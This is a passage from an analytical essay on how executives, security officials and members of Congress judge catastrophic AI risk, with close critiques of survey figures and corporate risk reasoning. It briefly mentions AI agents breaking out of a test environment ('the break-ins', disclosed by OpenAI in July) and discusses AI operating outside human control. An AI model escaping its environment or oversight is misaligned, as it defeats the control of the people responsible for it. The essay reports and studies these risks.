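The public reactions don't establish that Coxon's sacrifice made his warning credible. None of the legislators Solender quotes mentioned Coxon's shares. Representative Ted Lieu used the occasion to promote a bill requiring a "kill switch", but he was already one of the House Democrats' most vocal advocates of AI regulation. Legislators may also have been reacting to the July break-ins, which were still recent, or to an election less than two months away. A legislator might also respond to a post with more than 100 million views because voters had read it, whether or not he or she trusted its writer.

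Representative Greg Landsman's reaction is perhaps the best evidence that the source of the warning mattered. He called regulation "straightforward" because "everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated". He took the companies' support for rules as a reason to act, whereas Sacks treats it as a reason for suspicion. Nobody measured either man's trust in the companies before and after September, so both may only have been defending positions they already held.

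The highest-ranking Democrat on a House committee reacted differently. Speaking anonymously to Solender, the lawmaker said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

Trusting someone less because he warns of a danger that seems unlikely can be a reasonable inference, though it may sound closed-minded. Suppose two legislators each think a stranger is equally likely to be a careful expert, who warns whenever a danger is real and never otherwise, or an alarmist, who warns half the time whether or not it is real. The first legislator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the danger is real. After the stranger's warning, her estimate should rise to 75 percent, and her trust in him should stay the same. The second legislator starts with an estimate of 1 percent. His estimate should rise only to about 3 percent,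 and his confidence that the stranger is a careful expert should fall from 50 percent to about 2 percent, because he has much more reason to think he met an alarmist than to think the danger is real.

The reasoning depends on the 1 percent estimate he started with, and a legislator who knows little about AI may have no good basis for it. The anonymous Democrat acknowledged that Congress needed "a better handle" on the subject. This legislator supported a special committee on AI, partly because it could "do that work for me", but the committee's members would also have to decide which experts to believe.

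## Executives: catastrophe as a business risk

Large companies employ people to list what could go wrong, estimate what it would cost and recommend protection. An executive who hears that AI might cause a catastrophe can pass the warning to these staff, who already deal with fires, lawsuits and cyberattacks. But they plan on the assumption that the company, its customers and its insurers will still exist after the loss.

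### How managers think about risk

In decision theory, a risky choice is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability, and the chooser weighs the average outcome against how widely the outcomes vary. March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, compared this theory with studies of real managers and concluded that managers were "quite insensitive" to estimates of probability. The managers' decisions depended heavily on which performance targets they focused on, and they distinguished sharply between taking risks and gambling. In *Risk Taking* (1995), a book based on a survey of 700 managers, Shapira adds that managers think in scenarios more than in probabilities and want to stay in control of events. They also care more about the size of a possible loss than about its likelihood.

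This way of thinking often works well. If an engineer tells an executive that a new AI system has a 5 percent chance of leaking customer data, she will probably ask how to prevent a leak, which is more useful than debating whether the figure should be 4 percent. But a bank's chief executive may see a loss of control over AI as a gamble somebody else is taking, while the head of an AI company may see it as a risk she manages. Targets also direct executives' attention away from catastrophic risk. A chief executive who has promised to cut costs by 8 percent this year has a strong reason to study how AI affects costs, but a catastrophe in 2035 affects none of her targets.

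Even if managers care mostly about the size of a loss, extinction may not be the risk that alarms them most, partly because they first decide whether a risk deserves any attention.

### When a small probability becomes zero

*The impact of regret and worry on the threshold level of concern* (Robinson and Botzen, 2018) describes a rule that the economist Howard Kunreuther proposed. Under this rule, each person has a threshold probability, p*, usually without knowing it. If she thinks the probability of a harm is no higher than p*, she treats that probability as zero and sees no need for protection.

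Suppose a company has a 0.5 percent chance each year of losing $20 billion. The expected cost is 0.005 × $20 billion, or $100 million a year. A safeguard that halved the chance would save $50 million a year on average, so it would be worth buying for $30 million. But if the board treats any chance below 1 percent as zero, the safeguard looks like a waste of $30 million. If the company faced ten independent risks of this kind, a board that considered them one at a time would ignore all ten, even though their combined expected cost would be $1 billion a year and there would be a 4.9 percent chance each year that at least one of them happened.

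The board's answer also depends on the period it considers. A 0.5 percent chance per year is about 1.5 percent over three years and 14 percent over 30, so the risk can cross the threshold even if the yearly chance stays the same. Kunreuther and Useem (2018), in *Mastering Catastrophic Risk*, advise companies to use this effect by restating a yearly chance of 1 in 100 as a chance of more than 1 in 4 over 30 years. Both statements are accurate, but a board that can revisit its decision every year might reasonably ask why it should look 30 years ahead.

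Kunreuther and Useem based their advice on interviews with directors, executives and managers at more than 100 of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. They conclude that many decision makers are too optimistic and short-sighted, and see potential catastrophes as below their threshold of concern. Specialists can make the same mistakes. Kunreuther told PropertyCasualty360 (2010) that it was "very, very hard" to get even risk managers to pay attention to such events. In *A Framework for Risk Management of Extreme Events*, slides for a talk to actuaries, Kunreuther (2012) gives insurers as an example. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers charged nothing extra to cover terrorism, and afterwards most refused to cover it.

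Many of the companies had become more careful by the time of the interviews. One financial firm's chief risk officer said that anyone who relied on a 0.001 percent chance of a market shock was "doomed". Another preferred "reverse stress testing", in which a firm assumes a ruinous loss and works out what could cause it, without first estimating a probability. But these were risk specialists speaking after the 2008 financial crisis, and companies willing to discuss their planning for catastrophes may do more of it than others. A partnership with the insurer Travelers funded the interviews, and insurers benefit when executives worry about rare losses.

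Experiments give the threshold idea mixed support. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports that laboratory subjects bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones, and offers a threshold as one explanation. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4. Average bids were close to the expected loss at every probability except the lowest, 1 percent. At that probability the expected loss was 4 cents, but some people bid nothing and others bid far more than 4 cents.

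Robinson and Botzen's own results are harder to reconcile with a threshold as high as 1 percent. They asked 1,041 Dutch homeowners what they would pay to insure against a flood costing €60,000, at probabilities from 1 in 10,000 upwards. The researchers excluded 59 people who never bought insurance, and about 80 percent of the rest would pay something even at 1 in 10,000. However, the researchers told the homeowners the exact probability and counted payments of any size. People who worried more about floods tended to have lower thresholds, but better-educated people did not.

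Ignoring a rare risk can also be sensible. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest that finding out the true probability of a rare event takes effort or money, so people look into it only when they expect the benefit to be greater. An executive could pay several experts to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe and still get conflicting answers.

If managers ignore risks below some probability threshold and judge those above it mainly by the size of the loss, they should split into two groups, one indifferent to AI catastrophe and the other very alarmed. The available estimates could produce such a split. An executive who ignores risks below 1 percent could dismiss the forecasting tournaments' estimates, which were all below that level, but not the Delphi panel's, which were mostly 10 percent or higher.

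### Why extinction fits no company's accounts

Extinction looks oddly small in a company's accounts, even to an executive who has no threshold. Shareholders have limited liability, so a company can lose no more than it is worth. The table below shows the effect of this limit on a company worth $50 billion if each event has a 0.5 percent chance of happening in a year.

| Event | Harm to everyone | Loss to the company | Expected cost to the company |
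|---|---|---|---|
| Failure of a major product | $20 billion | $20 billion | $100 million |
| AI disaster that bankrupts the company | $5 trillion | $50 billion | $250 million |
| Human extinction | No meaningful figure | $50 billion | $250 million |

The company would lose no more financially from extinction than from bankruptcy, so a safeguard against extinction would be worth at most $250 million a year to it, regardless of the value to everyone else. The safeguard would be worth much less to a bank or a hospital group, because nothing such a company does is likely to change the probability of extinction by much.

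Corporate risk scores can have a similar ceiling. At one company in Kunreuther's slides, each business unit chose the 50 most relevant risks from a list of 105, scored them on impact, likelihood, speed and how well existing measures would reduce them, and then assessed the top ten. Suppose a unit instead multiplied only impact and likelihood, each scored from 1 to 5. Loss of control over AI might get 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood, giving 5. A supplier who is often late might get 2 and 4, giving 8. The supplier would rank higher because the impact scale stops at 5, however many people might die.

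Kunreuther and Useem measured a company's resilience by how long its share price took to recover after falling at least 20 percent relative to its industry's average. Information technology firms took an average of 132 weeks to recover. A catastrophe that hit a whole industry equally would not register on this measure, and after extinction there would be no market in which a share price could recover.

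Risk disclosures to shareholders are also weak evidence of what executives believe about catastrophic AI risk. Listed American companies must describe the main risks of investing in them in their annual reports. A retailer can therefore warn about lawsuits over its chatbot and legally omit human extinction, even if its directors worry about it. If Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public, their disclosures could be more informative, because their own products might cause a catastrophe and misleading investors is illegal.

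The limit on losses applies only to the company. In a catastrophe, a chief executive could also lose her own life, and her children if she has any. She might worry about extinction and still find no place for it in the company's annual risk review, so her answer to a survey could depend on whether she answered for herself or for her company.

### What surveys of executives have asked

The most quoted figure on executives and AI catastrophe is 42 percent, the share of chief executives surveyed at a Yale meeting in June 2023 who said AI could destroy humanity within ten years. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the 119 respondents included the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola. Of these, 8 percent said it could happen within five years and 34 percent said within ten. The other 58 percent said it could never happen and that they were "not worried".

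That last answer combines disbelief with a lack of worry, and respondents did not say how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future* describes the 42 percent as executives who "expected it might" happen, which is stronger than saying that AI has the potential to cause it. The respondents were a convenience sample from an invitation-only online event, and the 8 percent were about ten people. The poll is therefore evidence that many prominent executives were willing to consider the idea in 2023, but it can't show what share of all chief executives were, then or now.

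Eighty-seven percent of the chief executives disagreed that the opportunity in AI was "overstated". If the same people answered both questions, at least 29 percent must have rejected that claim and also said that AI could destroy humanity, even though people who like a technology usually see less danger in it. Those at the meeting did not seem inclined to stop using AI, and many gave examples of what it was already doing for their companies.

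More recent surveys are much larger but cover a different topic. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* draws on two of them, and the insurer Allianz (2026) publishes another, the Allianz Risk Barometer.

| Survey | Who answered | Result for AI | Did it ask about AI catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale, June 2023 | 119 chief executives | 42% said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years | Yes, but not how likely it was |
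| World Economic Forum, Executive Opinion Survey, March to June 2025 | Over 11,000 executives in 116 economies | Among the top five national risks in 20 countries | No |
| World Economic Forum, Global Risks Perception Survey, August and September 2025 | 1,302 people, 38% of them from business | 30th of 33 risks over two years, 5th over ten | Only about global catastrophes in general |
| Allianz Risk Barometer, published January 2026 | 3,338 customers, brokers and risk specialists | 2nd among business risks, up from 10th | Not in the main ranking |

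In the Global Risks Perception Survey, respondents rated the severity of "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", which the World Economic Forum defined as negative consequences for "individuals, businesses, ecosystems and/or economies". The average rating was 3.50 out of 7 for the next two years and 5.28 for the next ten. A respondent could have given a 7 because they expected mass unemployment or because they expected extinction. The Global Risks Report, which presents the survey results, calls loss of control to AI systems "the ultimate threat to societies", but respondents were not asked about it.

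The survey question closest to catastrophic AI risk was about the general outlook for technology. The five possible answers ranged from "calm", with a negligible risk of global catastrophes, to "stormy", with global catastrophes looming. According to the World Economic Forum, only 18 percent chose one of the two mildest answers for the next ten years, so the rest chose answers that mentioned at least a moderate risk of global catastrophes. But the technology category covers online fraud, disinformation and biotechnology as well as AI, and some people probably responded to words like "calm" and "stormy" without thinking much about catastrophes.

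Only 4 percent of respondents picked AI as the risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. This is consistent with Yale's 42 percent, because someone can believe that AI could destroy humanity within ten years and still think another risk is more likely to cause a crisis in 2026. AI's low rank among risks over the next two years is also ambiguous. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents may have thought AI's harms were still distant, or counted them under other risks such as disinformation and war.

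The Executive Opinion Survey asked executives which five risks were most likely to pose the biggest threat to their country over the next two years. German executives put AI first, ahead of an economic downturn, but the question was about harm to Germany and didn't specify any kind of harm from AI.

Allianz found that 32 percent of respondents named AI among the top business risks, behind only cyber incidents at 42 percent. Its announcement describes the concern as operational, legal and reputational, with examples such as biased models and unclear liability for harm. Nearly half of the respondents thought AI brought their industry more benefit than risk, and a fifth thought the opposite. Allianz also asked about "black swans", or rare, extreme events. Fifty-one percent thought a geopolitical conflict that paralysed global supply chains was plausible within five years, more than for any other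 scenario.

Past losses don't fully explain respondents' concern about AI. Allianz's *AI Risk* reports that confirmed losses from AI remain few and that AI would not rank among the main causes of loss on claims data alone. So executives can become concerned about a technology before it costs them much, at least when the harm resembles lawsuits and failures they already know. But the sample also included Allianz's brokers, underwriters and claims experts, some of whom would profit if businesses bought insurance against AI.

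All three recent surveys collected their answers before Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and before the break-ins that summer. None repeated Yale's question, so they can't show whether belief in an AI catastrophe has grown among executives since 2023.

### The heads of AI companies

Sam Altman of OpenAI said in early 2023 that the bad case for AI was "lights-out for all of us", as Taylor reports. Elon Musk said there was a chance AI would "go Terminator", and in March 2023 he signed a call for a six-month pause in developing powerful systems. By September 2026 he headed his own AI company, xAI. That month Anthropic's Dario Amodei mostly agreed with Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction.

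Not everyone at the top of the industry holds these beliefs. In June 2023 Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He argued that an AI system would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that people would not build a system they knew to be unsafe. He compared asking how to make AI safe so early to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Engineers indeed can't design every safeguard for a machine nobody has invented. But they can investigate a plane crash and correct the next design, whereas people could not correct a permanent loss of control. LeCun's employer had also invested heavily in AI, so a financial stake does not lead everyone to the same view of the risk.

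In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Musk were asking for more government oversight. Amodei announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

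Executives who sincerely fear a catastrophe may keep building the technology that might cause it because they think that stopping alone would achieve little. Suppose a chief executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if every company keeps building, 9.8 percent if only hers stops and 4 percent if they all stop. By stopping alone, she would give up most of her business to reduce the danger by 0.2 percentage points, while a rule that bound every company would reduce it by 6. She could honestly ask for such a rule and keep building until it was in place.

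A company can lose no more than it is worth, which adds to the pressure. For example, a company worth $500 billion might consider a training run with a 99 percent chance of adding $100 billion to its value and a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe costing the world $100 trillion. The company's expected gain would be $94 billion, because it could lose at most $500 billion. If the company's gain were the only benefit, the world's expected loss would be about $900 billion. A chief executive who considered only her shareholders would go ahead, even if she accepted the 1 percent figure.

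Another explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence so as to reach the conclusion they want. A chief executive who wants to keep building might persuade herself that the world is safer with her company in the lead, or that her safeguards are better than her rivals'. One company's safeguards may well be the best, but chief executives who each believe this about their own can't all be right. Under March and Shapira's distinction, she could think she was managing a risk while an outsider thought the same decision was a gamble.

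The third possibility is that executives warn of catastrophe for strategic reasons, since alarm might impress investors and lead to rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. Altman's 2023 warning is only weak evidence against this. It came years before the current push for regulation, but OpenAI already needed investors then.

Anthropic's six-week delay fits each explanation. It might be as long as a sincerely worried company dares to wait while its rivals continue. It might also be just long enough to reassure its leaders that they are being responsible, or an easy way to look responsible to others. A chief executive could have all of these motives at once.

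A limit that applied only to the largest training runs would be a better test of the strategic explanation. It would burden Anthropic and OpenAI heavily but not their small competitors, so a company that mainly wanted to shut out competitors should oppose it. A board could test for motivated reasoning by asking its chief executive to write down, before the company trains its next model, which safety results would make her stop. If the model produced those results and she found a reason to continue, competition might still explain her decision, but she would have to give that as her reason instead of deciding that the results no longer mattered.

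## What officials and legislators say they believe

Legislators leave a public record of their views on catastrophic AI risk in speeches, posts and bills, while executives can keep theirs private. Appointed officials and civil servants leave a much smaller record than legislators, and researchers struggle to get them to answer surveys. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who worked on a 2026 survey of American security officials, said her organisation had previously found this group "very difficult to reach" (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

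### Security officials on losing control

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, ran that survey. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *AI and the Future of National Security* that IST sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed questionnaires between 30 April and 15 July. Of the respondents, 87 percent were working or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included former under secretaries and retired generals. Nearly half of those with government experience had served in the Department of Defense, but only 17 percent, or about 16 people, had worked in or for Congress. The results therefore reflect officials' views much better than legislators'.

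When respondents ranked their top three threats from AI to US national security, 72 percent included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation followed at 51 percent. Security flaws in AI systems and "humans gradually ceding agency" to AI tied at 39 percent.

This ranking doesn't show that respondents consider misuse deadlier than loss of control. The question concerned national security, and people who have spent ten years studying enemies will probably think first of what an enemy could do. Someone worried about a sudden loss of control might also not have chosen an option about gradually ceding agency. But the 42 respondents who answered extra questions about nuclear weapons worried most about an accident, such as a false warning from an AI system leading to an unintended launch.

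Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, and 87 percent of respondents said 10 percent or more. But answers varied widely, with about a quarter of respondents at 15 percent or lower and another quarter at 75 percent or higher. Mauro reports that Tkeshelashvili said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" this would happen, but a median of 33 percent doesn't support that claim.

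Some of the spread in answers may come from the wording. "Outside human control" could mean that people permanently lose the ability to stop AI, or that an AI agent briefly leaves its test environment. The weaker kind had already happened by 21 July, six days after the survey closed, when OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in. An official who answered 75 percent with the weaker meaning in mind could be much less alarmed than a colleague who answered 15 percent with the stronger one in mind.

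Respondents gave much lower probabilities for mass deaths. Only 26 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. A respondent who answered 33 percent for AI outside human control within ten years and 3 percent for a catastrophe before 2050 must think that this loss of control would have at most a 9 percent chance of killing more than 10 million people by 2050 (3 divided by 33), even if every catastrophe she imagined began that way. She either had the weaker meaning in mind or expects people to limit the damage.

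Respondents' median forecast was 2032 for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and 2038 for AI that significantly surpasses humans, although 20 respondents said AI would never do the latter. In written comments, several respondents rejected these categories. One thought they were not "useful constructs to inform policy", and others suspected companies of manipulating the definitions to attract investment.

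Some respondents also had trouble with probabilities. For each forecast, respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of the development. Two gave the years in exactly reverse order, probably because they misread the labels, and another 17 gave years that were out of order in some other way. Such answers are contradictory, because a development can't have a 50 percent chance of happening by 2032 but only a 10 percent chance by 2035. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sensibly corrected the reversed answers and kept only the middle year from the other 17. But if about one in six respondents made such a mistake, their other percentages are probably rough too.

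### Is the risk more than they would accept?

Of the survey respondents who answered both relevant questions, 61 percent put the risk of an AI catastrophe "at or above" the level they considered acceptable. In the foreword, IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, and the retired general Jack Shanahan compare this with a decision the physicist Arthur Compton faced in 1942, when he had to estimate the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and then decide whether to go ahead.

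Respondents chose a range for how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. They also chose a range for the level of catastrophic risk society should tolerate for the economic and strategic gains from leading in AI. For tolerable risk, 35 percent of respondents set the limit below 1 percent, and 26 percent set it at 5 percent or higher, including 12 percent who would accept a risk of 20 percent or more. Another 24 percent were too uncertain to name a limit.

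Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave a concrete answer to both questions. Of these, 25 chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, 9 chose the same range and 22 chose a lower one. The majority in the headline therefore depends on counting the nine ties. Without them, the share is 45 percent of those 56 and 23 percent of all respondents. The heading on one published chart, that most experts place the risk "above" their threshold, is wrong.

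The table below shows how four imaginary officials would count if the ranges had boundaries at 1, 5, 10 and 20 percent.

| Official | Her estimate of the risk | The most she would accept | How she counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.1% | 0.9% | At her limit (same range) |
| Beth | 1.1% | 0.9% | Above her limit |
| Carol | 15% | 25% | Below her limit |
| Diane | 30% | 0.5% | Above her limit |

Anna is counted in the 61 percent because both her answers fall in the lowest range, even though she thinks the risk is only a ninth of what she would accept. Beth is counted because her tiny estimate slightly exceeds her near-zero limit. Carol is not counted, although she thinks a catastrophe is about 14 times as likely as Beth does. Most readers of the headline probably imagine someone like Diane, but the 61 percent figure doesn't show how many respondents were like her.

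There is a case for counting ties, where a respondent's estimate fell in the same range as her limit. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the limit in one place as the maximum that society should accept, but in a chart caption as a level at which pursuing AI leadership would be unacceptable. If respondents understood the question the second way, those with ties had given estimates that already reached a level they found unacceptable.

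A very low limit can also be reasonable. A 1 percent chance of 10 million deaths has an expected toll of 100,000, which few governments would knowingly accept from a new drug or type of aircraft. But a person who would accept no risk falls in the 61 percent even if she thinks the risk is tiny, so the figure depends on how strict people are as well as how much danger they see.

Between speed and safety, 38 percent of respondents wanted a balance, 32 percent favoured safety and 29 percent favoured speed. Only 12 percent wanted to "strongly prioritize" safety, and respondents as a group were not calling for development to stop. They agreed more on which kind of AI to avoid, as only 10 percent wanted to prioritise systems that were both general-purpose and highly autonomous.

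### Who answered and who paid

IST recruited a convenience sample through professional networks and respondents' suggestions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say this probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. More than 93 percent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some way, and 85 percent dealt with AI's risks or opportunities in their jobs. Officials who work on AI are more likely than others to spend 30 to 50 minutes on a questionnaire about it. IST offered $150 for completing it, which may have reduced this bias slightly.

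Missing answers could make a large difference. If all 111 respondents answered the question about AI outside human control, about 97 of them gave at least 10 percent. If the other 239 people invited had all given less than 10 percent, the share among everyone invited would have been 28 percent instead of 87. If they had all given 10 percent or more, it would have been 96 percent. The true share is probably not near either extreme, but the survey doesn't show where it is. Shanahan and Reiner write that IST chose the sample size to ensure that respondents were "not overly biased in either direction". A larger sample reduces errors due to chance, but it doesn't correct for differences between people who agree to take part and people who don't.

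Respondents' professional interest in AI could affect their answers. They may know more about the danger than other officials do, but they may also benefit if the government treats AI as dangerous, because it would then need more people like them. Their ranking of misuse ahead of other threats does not necessarily contradict Lennart Sjöberg's finding that experts see the risks they manage as much smaller than the public does. The ranking doesn't show how large they think the risk is, and the survey had no comparison group of people with other jobs.

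The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, funded the survey and partnered with IST on it. The institute also hosts a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A funder with that position might want the survey to find alarm and could influence its questions, and officials who distrust the funder might decline to take part. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and the survey team also consulted forecasting specialists. Some of the published results don't help the funder's case, such as the low estimates of extinction risk and the sizeable minority that favours speed. Heavy interference therefore seems unlikely, but the emphasis on the 61 percent is a reason to read the underlying figures.

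### Counting believers in Congress

Several people have tried to classify the views of every member of Congress from public sources. In January 2026, one analyst used Anthropic's model Claude to search the web for each member's statements about AI, then used an OpenAI model to score how seriously members took artificial general intelligence (AGI) and how concerned they were about existential risk. AGI means AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. The news organisation NOTUS later built a database of members' statements and bills and sorted members by their attitude to AI in general. In November, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) graded members of the next Congress on whether they had made statements that took catastrophic risk seriously.

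| Project | Who did the coding | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| January analysis | Claude collected statements and an OpenAI model scored them | About 20 members took AGI seriously; 151 had said nothing substantial about AI |
| NOTUS | A reporter, who then made corrections after hearing from members' offices | Of 256 members, nearly 70% of Republicans were positive about AI and nearly 60% of Democrats were critical |
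| Amram | Claude, followed by human checks | 42 senators and 120 House members got one of the top two grades |

The figures of 20 for January and 162 for November are not comparable counts of believers. To be among the 20, a member had to take AGI seriously, and several of them spoke only about losing a race to China. Amram's top two grades include milder statements about catastrophe. The midterm elections had also changed the membership, and the September warnings had given far more members a reason to speak. Some members may also have changed their minds, but identifying them would require applying one set of rules to the same members' statements from both dates.

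Amram's figures are 42 percent of the Senate and about 28 percent of the House. The Senate figure is more reliable because Amram checked Claude's grades for nearly every senator but could not check the House as thoroughly. Errors in such a count don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose Claude missed 10 percent of the House members who deserved a top grade and wrongly gave one to 10 percent of the rest. Because far more members did not deserve a top grade than did, more would be wrongly included than missed, and a count of 120 would mean that the true number was about 96.

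AI models make this kind of research possible for people without a staff. The January analysis cost a few hundred dollars, while a person would need months to read everything that the 535 members of Congress had said about AI. Its author compared many of the quotations with their sources and found that Claude had rarely invented anything. But a model can copy a quotation correctly and still misjudge what it shows. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, has said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction deserves attention, because "one in a 1000 happens". He clearly takes the risk seriously, but the quotation doesn't show whether he thinks the chance is one in a thousand or one in three. Claude's maker, Anthropic, takes a public position on catastrophic risk. Nobody has shown that this affects Claude's grading, but two people could test this by grading a random sample of members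 without seeing Claude's grades.

The NOTUS reporter classified members as critical of AI if, for example, they sponsored a bill for more safeguards or worried about privacy, which is different from believing in a catastrophe. A senator could be critical because data centres raise electricity bills and still consider the idea of human extinction from AI absurd. Another could be positive because he wants America to have powerful systems before China does, yet be deeply worried about what those systems might do.

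### What public statements leave out

The NOTUS project also produced some evidence of how members manage their public image. When its reporter emailed every member to ask whether their classification was right, Democrats' press staff objected to the word "critical". Representative Dave Min, a Democrat, had warned of "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects. After the email, he sent a statement that also praised AI's "tremendous innovation", and NOTUS moved him to "mixed". It moved about a dozen Democrats this way, which lowered the share of Democrats it classified as critical from roughly 68 percent to just under 60. Only one Republican office asked for a change, saying its member was "very positive" rather than mixed.

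Both of Min's statements could be sincere, and he may have a mixed view. Still, his answer depended partly on whether he was speaking at a roundtable or replying to a reporter who offered him a label. A Brookings Institution expert told NOTUS that the AI industry was spending heavily on the 2026 elections, which gives members of Congress another reason to choose their words carefully.

Silence is even harder to interpret. The 151 members without a substantial statement in January may have been indifferent, worried but unsure what to say, or waiting for their party to take a position. Statements can also make lawmakers seem more worried than they are. The senior House Democrat who anonymously told Solender that Jacob Coxon was "wrong" about extinction also supported a special committee on AI, and a coder who saw only that support might reasonably have counted this lawmaker as worried.

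Bills have the same limitation. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025, nearly a year before Coxon resigned, so they were not merely reacting to the September warnings. According to the text on congress.wiki, the act's testing programme would help Congress determine whether AI systems could escape human oversight or "pose existential threats to humanity". Sponsoring a bill takes more effort than posting on social media, but a senator who put the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent could still sincerely vote to find out more.

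### Values or party loyalty?

The party split in the NOTUS data fits two explanations. One is cultural cognition, a theory developed by the Yale law professor Dan Kahan and others, according to which people tend to judge dangers in ways that fit their values and the views of the groups they belong to. Even without being aware of it, a senator who values free enterprise has a motive to doubt any danger that would justify regulating business, and one who distrusts concentrated wealth has a motive to believe in a danger that rich companies create.

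The other explanation is that legislators follow party cues. Few have time to study AI, so they may adopt the position of a leader they trust or fear. If so, their views should shift when the leader's do, even though their values have not changed.

The history of AI policy in Congress offers some evidence that members take cues from their party. In 2024, House leaders appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, and all 24 endorsed its 85 recommendations. By the time of the NOTUS project, opinion largely followed party lines. Members' basic values seem unlikely to have changed so quickly, but a new president had taken office. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, told NOTUS that President Trump's "hands-off approach" had "really set things back in Congress". Representative Vince Fong, a Republican, called the president's leadership "critical". In September 2026, WPLG's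 *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) described Trump as largely brushing off the warnings, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus to the president's opposition to regulation.

The agreement of 2024 may have been shallower than it looks, though. The leaders chose the task force's members, who presumably had more interest in AI than their colleagues did. In the states, the parties had already divided. *Perceptions of AI Ethics Policies Among Scientists and Engineers in Policy-Related Roles* (Weichert, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study of state AI legislation from 2018 to 2022, which found that Republican legislators were significantly less likely than Democrats to vote for AI bills centred on consumer protection. A cue that Trump gave in 2025 cannot explain those votes. They fit older disagreements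 about regulating business, which could reflect values, earlier party cues or both. Because the bills concerned consumer protection, the votes aren't evidence of what legislators believe about extinction.

Concern about catastrophe divides the parties less clearly than regulation does. In the January analysis, members who took AGI seriously did not lean clearly to either side. Most of those most concerned about existential risk were Democrats, but the overall pattern was mostly noise. Moderates seemed somewhat less concerned than members at either end of the political spectrum, although the analyst warned that the sample was small and the pattern hardly rigorous.

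Hawley and Bernie Sanders are examples of concern about AI at both ends of the political spectrum. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on 23 September, Sanders and other lawmakers presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Hawley, a conservative Republican, has said that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". A week before the Sanders bill was presented, he and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes this as an unusual case of cooperation.

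Party cues don't explain Hawley's position well, because he promoted testing while his party's leader was resisting regulation. Cultural cognition explains it better, since people with different values can find the same technology threatening for different reasons. Sanders distrusts the billionaires who own AI, while Hawley fears for a traditional idea of what a human being is. But if Hawley had dismissed the danger, the theory's supporters could have attributed that to his conservatism just as plausibly. A fair test would measure legislators' values first, then use them to predict who would be alarmed.

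Politicians well away from the extremes are also concerned. While Mitt Romney was in the Senate, he and fellow Republican Jerry Moran joined Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King in proposing federal oversight of the most advanced models. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Reed's office, lists biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, all of which involve misuse. This focus may have helped the senators agree, because security officials in both parties have worried about such weapons for decades.

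At a 2025 hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, members of both parties also asked about loss of control. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of advanced systems, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, asked about the risks of automating AI research. Another Republican, Dusty Johnson, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Republicans may find it easier to express such fears on a committee devoted to China, because they can worry about what a Chinese AI might do without favouring regulation of American companies.

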